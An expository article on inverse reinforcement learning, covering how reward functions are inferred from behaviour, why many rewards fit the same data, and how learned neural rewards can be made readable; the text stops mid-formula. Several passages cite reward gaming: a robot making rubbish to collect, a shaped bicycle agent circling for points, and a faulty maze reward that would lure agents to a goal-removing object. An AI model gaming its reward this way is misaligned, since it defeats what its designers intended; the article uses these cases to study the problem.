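# Readable and Adaptive Reward Functions Inferred from Behaviour

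## What a reward function is and how one is inferred from behaviour

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, starts from such a rule. The program tries actions, receives the numbers and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. For chess the rule is short (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). For driving or clearing a table, nobody knows exactly what the rule should be. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. It takes recorded behaviour from a person, animal or machine and estimates a reward function that would explain it. An analyst can then use the estimate to predict what the same agent will do in new circumstances, or to train another agent.

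A reward function applies wherever someone can compute its terms, whereas a direct copy of the behaviour, though simpler to make, is reliable only in situations like those on record. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper gave the field its early algorithms, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). As the method has grown, however, reward functions have not always stayed succinct. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest published application is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. No one can read the model, though it improved route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

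The aim is therefore to produce rewards automatically, in a form that people can read, and to revise them as behaviour changes. Automation matters because people write rewards badly. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeats a textbook case in which a robot that earns points for collecting rubbish can earn more by making rubbish to collect. Readability makes a reward easier to check and correct. The usual check on a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch the result, but as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* points out, bad behaviour may then come from a wrong reward or from failed training, and good behaviour in the test environment doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a slightly different one. Someone who can read the reward can look for the fault directly and change the term that causes it. Revision matters mostly for prediction,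 since a reward that fitted last year's behaviour may predict an agent's behaviour poorly once its aims have changed.

### States, policies and values

IRL uses the terms of the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation, or state, depends only on the present state and the action taken. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a), and the probability that this action leads to state s′ is p(s′ | s, a). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

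- A state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: sₜ ∈ S, where S is the set of possible states and t the time step.
- An action is one of the options open to the agent: aₜ ∈ A.
- A policy gives the probability of each action in each state: π(a | s), with Σₐ π(a | s) = 1.
- The return is the discounted total of rewards along a trajectory: G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …
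- The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there under its policy: V(s) = E[G | s₀ = s].
- The Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over s′.
- The advantage compares that action with the policy's usual conduct: Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function r and searches for a good policy π. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the analyst observes π, or more often a set of trajectories generated by it, and tries to infer r.

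### From Russell's question to matching features

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998: given measurements of an agent's behaviour and of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical surroundings, find the reward function that the agent is optimising. Two years later Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. For a finite set of states the test is an inequality. Let R list the reward of every state, let P₁ hold the transition probabilities under the action that the policy prescribes, and let Pₐ hold those under some alternative. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

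(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the policy, so the inequality requires the prescribed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any alternative would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequality, as do a great many other reward functions. Ng and Russell chose among them with a linear programme that maximises the gap between the best action and the next best, minus a penalty on large rewards. The penalty pushes most entries of R to zero.

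A table with one reward per state is impractical for a road network or a robot arm. The usual solution is to describe states by a few features, measurable properties such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Expected return then depends on behaviour only through the expected total of each feature. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this property in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner with the same expected feature totals as the expert must earn the same expected return, whatever the expert's weights are, and their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance even when it never recovers the expert's reward. This is enough for someone who only needs a system that performs well, but it is a problem for someone who wants to read the reward, because successful imitation is no evidence that the weights are right.

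### The Boltzmann model

These early methods also sit badly with people who are inconsistent. The Boltzmann model, which economists know as multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers as softmax, assumes that an agent picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Some versions divide every Q by a "temperature". Near zero, the agent almost always takes the best option; at a very high temperature it picks at random. Setting the temperature to 1, as in what follows, fixes the unit of reward. One consequence does most of the work in practice: the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their Q-values.

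Take a commuter with two ways to work, a road that takes 4 minutes and is noisy, and a park path that takes 6 minutes and is quiet. Suppose the reward for a trip is minus w₁ times the minutes, plus w₂ if the route is quiet. There is only one decision, so each Q-value is simply the reward of the route:

Q(road) = −4w₁

Q(park) = −6w₁ + w₂

The difference is w₂ − 2w₁. Over ten mornings the commuter takes the park path eight times, which makes the odds 4 to 1, and so

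w₂ − 2w₁ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed choices most probable, gives the same answer. If p is the probability of taking the park, the log-likelihood of the ten mornings is 8 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.8. This means that, for the commuter, the reward from quiet exceeds the penalty for two extra minutes by 1.39 units. One equation cannot determine two weights, a problem that extends well beyond this example. The estimate of 1.39 is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.8, because it is based on only ten mornings.

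*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats choices like the commuter's two mornings by road as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists prefer to assume the commuter chose the better route every time, but for reasons the observer cannot see, such as rain or a late start. If those hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, both explanations give the same formula and the same fitted weights, so the data cannot show whether the commuter made a mistake or had a reason.

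The formula also applies to preference data, which record which of two or more behaviours or answers a person preferred. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two options, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), and training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices likely. Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons in 2017 to train agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks, with a neural network as the reward model, and developers of language models fit reward models to people's choices between answers. If a commuter answered "park" to eight of ten such questions, the equation would be the same as before. But the questioner can also ask about routes the commuter has never taken, such as a quiet 10-minute path. Gleave and Toyer note that comparisons can in this way avoid ambiguity that demonstrations leave, but that they require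 more mental work from the person answering.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Most behaviour involves a sequence of choices. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the exponential rule from single options to whole trajectories. They began with the requirement that the model reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many probability distributions over trajectories do so, and they took the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most spread-out distribution that still meets the requirement, on the grounds that any other would build in preferences for which the data give no warrant. Where actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

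P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w).

Here τ is a trajectory, f(τ) the list of its feature totals, w the list of weights, and Z(w) the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. For m demonstrations the log-likelihood is

L(w) = Σᵢ w·f(τᵢ) − m ln Z(w).

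The slope of this function with respect to each weight is the demonstrated total of that feature minus the total expected under the model. The fitting procedure uses this slope to improve an initial guess at the weights. It works backwards from the goal to compute the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to compute how often the model visits each state. It then compares the resulting feature totals with the demonstrated ones, raises the weight of any feature whose expected total is too low, lowers the weight of any whose expected total is too high, and repeats. The function has a single peak, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower one. In the commuter's case, the search stops when the model matches the commuter's average of 5.6 minutes and has a quiet trip on 80% of mornings, as the commuter does.

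Applying the exponential rule to whole trajectories gives different probabilities from applying it to individual actions, each scored by the return of its best continuation. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Applying the rule to actions splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, even though its reward is no higher. Applying the rule to trajectories gives each route a third.

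When the environment is random, the entropy of a whole trajectory includes that randomness, so maximising it biases the model towards risky actions. The later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It keeps the Boltzmann formula at every step but redefines the value of a state as V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), so that a state with more good options is worth more. The log-probability of an action is then its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and the log-likelihood is the sum of ln π(aₜ | sₜ) over every recorded step. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this objective to study payment fraud, so the approach is still in use.

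The method uses a probability distribution over trajectories and produces one set of reward weights, but accounts of it are sometimes unclear about what the distribution covers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, although the entropy in its equations is that of trajectories. A separate family of methods, called Bayesian IRL, does give a probability for each plausible reward function, but those methods have proved hard to scale.

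The first large test used taxis. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network as over 300,000 segments. Their reward had 22 features, describing road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the driver's route, against 72.38% for a model that picked the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 52.98% of trips, against 43.12% for the fastest-route model. (Rawat and Rust describe the result as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, which conflates the two measures.) The gain over the fastest route was moderate. The weights are perhaps more interesting here, because the researchers could convert them into seconds and plot the penalty for a hard left turn, a mile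 of local road or each additional segment (1.4 seconds).

### What "readable" and "adaptive" mean

Whether those taxi weights were readable depends on what a reader wants to do with them. Devidze defines interpretability as how easily people can understand and diagnose a reward function, which covers at least three abilities that do not always go together.

A person may be able to simulate the reward, which means working out by hand the number it gives to a particular case. Suppose the commuter's weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.39, one of many pairs that fit. The reward for a trip through the park is then −3 + 2.39 = −0.61. A person may be able to break the reward into parts that each mean something on their own, such as the value of quiet, which is 2.39 / 0.5, or nearly 5 minutes of travel. Or a person may be able to use the reward to predict behaviour, for example that the commuter would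 take the park path only about 35% of the time if a diversion stretched it to 10 minutes.

All three occur together in a case this small, but not in chess. A child can simulate the reward in chess, but grandmasters cannot use it to predict what a strong program will play, because all the difficulty lies in the planning between reward and move. The taxi reward is easy to break into parts, but predicting a route from it means comparing paths across a whole city, which people would need a computer to do. A short formula therefore doesn't prove that people understand what an agent will do, and only tests on people can show whether they do. Devidze also warns that a reward simplified for human readers may lose detail that a learning agent needs.

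"Adaptive" covers two different activities. One is tracking, which means revising an inferred reward when the observed agent's behaviour changes. If the commuter takes the park on only three of the next ten mornings, the estimate of w₂ − 2w₁ falls from 1.39 to ln(3/7), about −0.85, so the revised reward should give quiet less weight relative to time. But if the path had merely become longer, the commuter might have switched to the road with the same weights as before, and the method should then update the minutes and leave the reward unchanged.

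Retuning means redesigning a reward to suit what a learning agent currently does, while the task and everyone's preferences stay the same. In the scheme that Devidze studies, a teacher who already knows how to do the task examines the learner's current policy, chooses the reward that will teach it most at that point, lets it train, and then repeats the process. A robot that cannot yet find the door might earn points for approaching it, and stop earning them once it goes through reliably. A retuned reward is a teaching aid, so it is judged by whether the learner improves, whereas a tracked reward is judged by whether it correctly describes an agent's aims. *ROOT* (2026) is a borderline case. It rewrites a reward program based on videos of the policy that program produced, which resembles retuning, but it trains every new policy from scratch, so there is no single learner whose progress the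 reward follows.

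## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

The commuter's ten mornings gave one equation, w₂ − 2w₁ = 1.39, for two unknown weights. The pairs (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1.39), (0.5, 2.39) and (1, 3.39) all satisfy it, so all three predict that the commuter takes the park path 80% of the time. Suppose roadworks lengthen that path to 12 minutes while the road still takes 4. The log-odds become w₂ − 8w₁, and the three pairs predict the park with probability 0.80, 0.17 and 0.01. All three rewards are very easy to read, but at least two are wrong. Another hundred mornings with the old travel times would give a more precise estimate of the 1.39 but would not show which pair is right.

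### Potential-based shaping

With two features, the candidate rewards form only a line, but the family is far larger if the reward can take any value in any state. The result that describes this larger family comes from work on a different problem, reward shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to guide a learning agent, and it easily goes wrong. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can then earn a point per round trip by riding back and forth forever, so the goal is no longer worth reaching. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into a version of this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle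 rode in circles around its starting point.

The cure is to charge for steps back whatever steps forward earn. In general, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory the discounted extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every later potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. (This needs γ below 1 and bounded potentials or, without discounting, a final state of potential 0 that the agent always reaches in the end.) What remains depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot choose, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Starting the sum from any state s and action a gives

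Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Boltzmann probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on differences between Q-values, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the shaped reward from the original. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number can make the best policy suboptimal.

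A chain of three states shows how this affects a reader. A traveller starts at home, can cross a bridge and finishes at the office. The discount factor is 0.9, and the simple reward is 1 for arriving at the office. The bridge has potential 10, and home and the office have potential 0.

| Move | Simple reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
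| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge to office | 1 | 0 − 10 | −9 |
| Stay on the bridge | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | −1 |
| Bridge to home | 0 | 0 − 10 | −10 |

Going on to the office is still the best move under the rewards in the right-hand column, although anyone reading them would conclude that the traveller loves the bridge and dreads the office. From the bridge, going on is worth −9, waiting a step first is worth −9.1, and going home and coming back is worth −9.19. Under the simple reward, the same three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, each 10 more than before. An analyst can remove shaping as easily as add it, so one remedy is to look for the simplest equivalent reward before showing it to anyone, though the simplest may not be the one the traveller has.

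Economists found the same limit independently. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that if two rewards produce the same choice probabilities in the same environment and with the same discount factor, they differ essentially by a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour does not determine the reward in states the agent never visits.

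### When the environment changes

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) establishes exactly what an observer can recover about a reward function under the three usual behavioural models: perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model and maximum causal entropy. It assumes a finite environment in which every state is reachable, and an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly. Under the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, the observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, which shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average the same. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that makes its connection on 80% of mornings. A reward of 1 for making the connection averages 0.8 per ride, as does a reward of 4 for missing it. The two rewards produce identical behaviour until the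 bus company makes the connection certain, when the first averages 1 per ride and the second averages 0.

As long as nothing changes, this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward still in the running ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, which is good news for anyone who wants to train an imitator in the same setting. (The optimality model does worse. Except in the smallest possible problem, with one state and two actions, rewards that share their best policies can disagree about the ranking of the rest.)

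The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank policies the same way. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, provided that actions have some influence on what happens next. In the bridge example, if the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.88, staying on the bridge for ever gives a return of −1/(1 − 0.88), or about −8.3, under the shaped reward, while going to the office still gives −9, so the best policy is now never to reach the office. These are worst cases, and they don't imply that a typical learned reward transfers this badly.

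Still, researchers often infer a reward in order to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They concluded that lowering the tax on cars and raising it on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such a forecast depends on both the behaviour in the data and the assumptions used to choose one set of preferences from all those that fit.

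### When the behavioural model is wrong

So far the observer has had the right behavioural model, but in practice nobody does. People discount the future in ways that the standard formula doesn't capture, and many dislike risk. Skalse and Abate therefore used two tests to study which errors each model can tolerate. The weaker test is whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter test is whether it ranks all policies the same way.

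| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Only if the agent takes the best action most often in every state, and every action sometimes | Only if the agent is Boltzmann at some other temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only if the agent gives entropy some other weight |
| Optimality | No error tolerated | No error tolerated |

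A wrong temperature does little harm, since it multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the exchange rate between quiet and minutes unchanged. A wrong discount factor, or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes, fails even the weaker test under all three models. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) calls the result for the discount factor somewhat surprising, because people often choose it more or less arbitrarily.

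An agent's mistaken beliefs can mislead anyone who reads the inferred reward to learn what the agent wants. Suppose the commuter wrongly thinks the road takes 9 minutes. The true equation is then w₂ + 3w₁ = 1.39, and w₁ = 0.46 with w₂ = 0 fits it, which describes a person who hates delay and doesn't care about quiet. An analyst who uses the real 4 minutes will find that w₂ is at least 1.39 and report a taste for quiet. Nothing in the output reveals the error. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the calculation still yields a well-defined reward, but it need not be the agent's own.

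Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard behavioural models guarantees that a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. One difficulty is that quite different rewards can produce nearly the same behaviour. A faint preference for the park and a faint preference for the road both put the commuter close to 50–50, so a small disturbance in the behaviour can make one preference look like the other. Experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) are a little more encouraging. They found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

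### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a behavioural model and a reward cannot both be learned from behavioural data alone. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of that person's skill and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

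Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd pairs turn out to be very short:

- a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
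- a planner that picks the smallest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The pairs above are short because each can be built from any program that correctly describes the person, including their goals and biases. One more instruction, to run the planner on the reward, produces the person's behaviour, and a few more turn that behaviour into any of the pairs. The pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation available. The correct explanation probably is much longer, because it has to specify, for instance, how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

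That last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree, across cultures and even with their own earlier opinions, about what counts as rational. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they assume one in which the basic operations are short. Their other argument doesn't need the conjecture. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the new explanation is almost the same length, but now the person has the opposite goals and systematically acts against them. The commuter who takes the park on eight mornings in ten might prefer it by 1.39 units and usually choose well, or might prefer the other route by 1.39 units and choose each route with probability proportional to the exponential of minus its value.

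The difference doesn't affect prediction, and *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post on the paper, calls such preferences "prediction-identical". But it matters for a machine meant to help the commuter, which should recommend more parks under one reading and fewer under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what approximately rational behaviour looks like, and that observation alone can't supply these, however much data there is. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, and the result doesn't rule it out.

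### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to watch the same agent in more than one environment. Suppose the diversion goes ahead and the commuter takes the 12-minute path on 2 of the next 12 mornings. The odds are 1 to 5, so w₂ − 8w₁ = −1.61. Subtracting this from the original equation gives 6w₁ = 3, so w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.39. This works only if the weights are the same in both equations. If the commuter's tastes may have shifted, the two equations contain four unknowns and the weights are again undetermined. Methods that track changing goals face this extra difficulty.

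Earlier theoretical work found that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine a reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the one expected to be most informative about the parts of the reward still in doubt. They prove an upper bound on the worst-case loss across those environments that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Other environments may add a further loss, from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features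 and that the expert follows the entropy model at a known temperature, though a milder version allows for some error in the expert.

In tests on 100 small random mazes, active choice without the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wanders at random in these mazes, which shows that all the other squares are worth the same. Villin and colleagues also used randomly generated problems to test the learned rewards in 1,000 unseen environments. After 100 demonstrations in a varied set, the worst-case loss was 0.126 for active choice without the initial cycle, 0.196 for rotation and 0.244 for a reward learned in one environment. Directly copying the expert from one environment gave a loss of 0.200. A reward learned in one environment thus transferred slightly worse than imitation, which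 counts against the usual claim that rewards transfer better than copied behaviour. All the experts were simulated and followed the assumed model, and extra environments do not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed goals.

Another response is to report every reward that fits the behaviour, known as the feasible set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build such sets from several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the feasible set contains the rewards that respect all the limits. Suppose someone vouches that the commuter loses at most 0.3 units per trip on average. If the park is better, the commuter loses w₂ − 2w₁ on the 20% of mornings spent on the road. If the road is better, the commuter loses 2w₁ − w₂ on the other 80%.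 The feasible set is then every pair (w₁, w₂) for which w₂ − 2w₁ lies between about −0.38 and 1.5.

This approach doesn't need a Boltzmann model. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator never enlarges the set, and that it shrinks the set if it spends enough time, relative to its declared limit, in situations no earlier demonstrator visited. If the demonstrators are varied enough, none of them needs to be close to optimal. However, someone has to know the right limits to declare, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. The set also keeps some useless members, such as a reward that is the same everywhere, so anyone who wants to train an agent must still choose a reward from it. A set can give readers a more accurate picture of what is known than a single formula. On the commuter's original line, for example, every pair that penalises travel time at all makes quiet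 worth more than two minutes of travel, so this conclusion holds whichever of those pairs is correct.

Stronger assumptions about the form of the reward also shrink the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. If the only feature in the bridge example is arrival at the office, the shaped reward cannot arise, because a bonus for the bridge cannot be expressed. A short feature list makes the reward easier to read and identify, but if the traveller does like bridges, the method has to attribute that preference to something else. Asking people what they meant by an unclear choice can also provide information that behaviour lacks.

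Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept that some assumptions are unavoidable and let the analyst decide where to put them. Their framework divides everything that produces a decision into parts that the analyst fixes and parts that the data determine. The reward can be among the fixed parts. In their main example, the agent maximises

expected reward − α × (decision cost) − β × (model cost) − η × (updating cost),

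where the costs measure how far the agent departs from default habits in choosing actions, in picturing how the world works and in revising beliefs. The fitted values of α, β and η then describe the decision-maker in terms that a reward alone leaves out, such as how flexible a doctor's choices are or how optimistic the doctor's beliefs. Jarrett and colleagues favour models with only a few states, which medical researchers already use for conditions such as dementia, because people can follow them.

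The descriptions are readable, but they depend on what the analyst fixed. A second commuter, for example, chooses the park on six mornings in ten. If the analyst fixes the temperature at 1, this commuter appears to like the park less than the first does, with a preference of 0.41 units instead of 1.39. If the analyst instead fixes the weights at the first commuter's values, the temperature comes out at 3.4, and the second commuter appears to have the same tastes but choose less consistently. Both accounts fit the ten mornings equally well. Likewise, a comparison between two doctors holds only if both pursue the goal that the analyst has fixed for them.

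## Looking inside rewards learned by neural networks

A short feature list keeps a reward readable, but someone has to choose the features in advance. Nobody has a complete list for camera images or written answers, so researchers usually let a neural network learn its own features. The network turns its input into hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the reward is typically a weighted sum of the last set. Anyone can print the weights, but the activations they multiply have no names. Given a GPS trace of the commuter's trip through the park, the network might return a reward of −0.61 even though no part of the network corresponds to quiet.

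The reward value also means little on its own, since its unit is arbitrary and shaping may have raised or lowered it. A move with a reward of 5 may be good, bad or neutral.

Finally, the network may be accurate only in situations like those in its training data. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives an example from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network to distinguish demonstrations from a policy's behaviour while the policy learns to make them hard to distinguish. In a simulated maze, the policy trained alongside the network had an average return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished network got −27.3, apparently because it passed through situations that the first policy had avoided. Held-out test data would not have exposed the fault. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*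 that optimising a reward takes the agent away from the data used to check that reward.

Several methods try to explain a network's reward after training. Such an explanation may make sense to a reader (plausibility) without describing what the network computes (faithfulness). The usual test of faithfulness is to change whatever the explanation mentions and see whether the output changes as predicted.

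### Saliency maps

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, were among the first to apply such tools to rewards. They expected rewards to be easier to understand than policies, because an aim is often simpler than the means of achieving it. They borrowed Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a passenger in a strange city who cannot predict any of the driver's turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport.

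A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the output. For small images, Michaud and colleagues measured how much the reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. For video games, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded the effect. They used the maps to form hypotheses, which they then tested on hand-made inputs.

In one test, an agent moved around an 11 × 11 image towards a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The network learned from examples labelled with that reward, which is much easier than learning from human behaviour. The agent hides the goal on arrival, so applying the true rule requires checking the image from before the move to see where the goal was. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that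 it output 1 whenever no goal was visible. When they deleted the goal from the image, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0, although the agent had just reached the first. With many goals in view, it was strongly negative.

Here the explanation is faithful, because it correctly predicted the network's outputs for inputs the network had never seen. But it didn't predict what an agent would do. In a new maze with two goals, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. Reaching a goal was still the best option, so policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. The reward would fail badly in a maze containing an object that removes all the goals, since the agent would head for that object.

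The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The region that most affected the reward was the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. (In Breakout the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball.) Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on the noisy reward earned 540 points, 58% of what the true reward achieved without the display. With the display in place, the figure was only 41%.

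Michaud and colleagues concluded that interpreting rewards may require different tools from interpreting policies. Standard tools treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes every output but not the agent's behaviour, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change few outputs but send the agent somewhere else. They also warn that saliency maps can create a false sense of security because they may miss a fault. This is why the follow-up tests on hand-made inputs matter, but such tests are not routine. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that researchers who apply saliency maps to trained agents typically inspect a few cases by eye.

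### Finding a simpler equivalent

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search the shaped versions of a learned reward r for the one that is easiest to read:

minimise J(r′) over Φ, where r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The method minimises J, a proxy for how hard the reward is to read. One choice is the average size of the reward, |r′|, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth curves. A second network, trained by gradient descent, can represent the potential Φ. The method needs only the outputs of the original network, so it works however that network was built.

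Jenner and Gleave's main example is a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and in each case the search recovered something close to the original.

The choice of J affects what the reader sees. In the example of the traveller's bridge, the five shaped rewards were 9, 0, −9, −1 and −10, with an average size of 5.8. Undoing the shaping gives 1 for arriving at the office and 0 for the other moves, which reduces the average size to 0.2. Another potential reduces it to 0.076, giving 0 for both moves towards the office, −0.09 for staying at home, −0.1 for waiting on the bridge and −0.19 for turning back. Both versions are readable and equivalent, but the first describes a traveller who values arriving and the second describes one who dislikes delay. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing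 people several simplified versions, each using a different J.

The simplified reward differs from the network's reward only by shaping, which makes it faithful in a strong sense but also limits the method. When Jenner and Gleave applied it to networks that had learned from preference comparisons or by adversarial IRL, the grids remained hard to read. They infer that these networks had learned rewards that differed from the true one by more than shaping, and that the remaining noise probably shows the errors accurately. Their evidence that simplified rewards are easier to understand is the plots themselves, and they did not test this on readers.

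### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a true reward is available, researchers can compare a learned reward with it directly. The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

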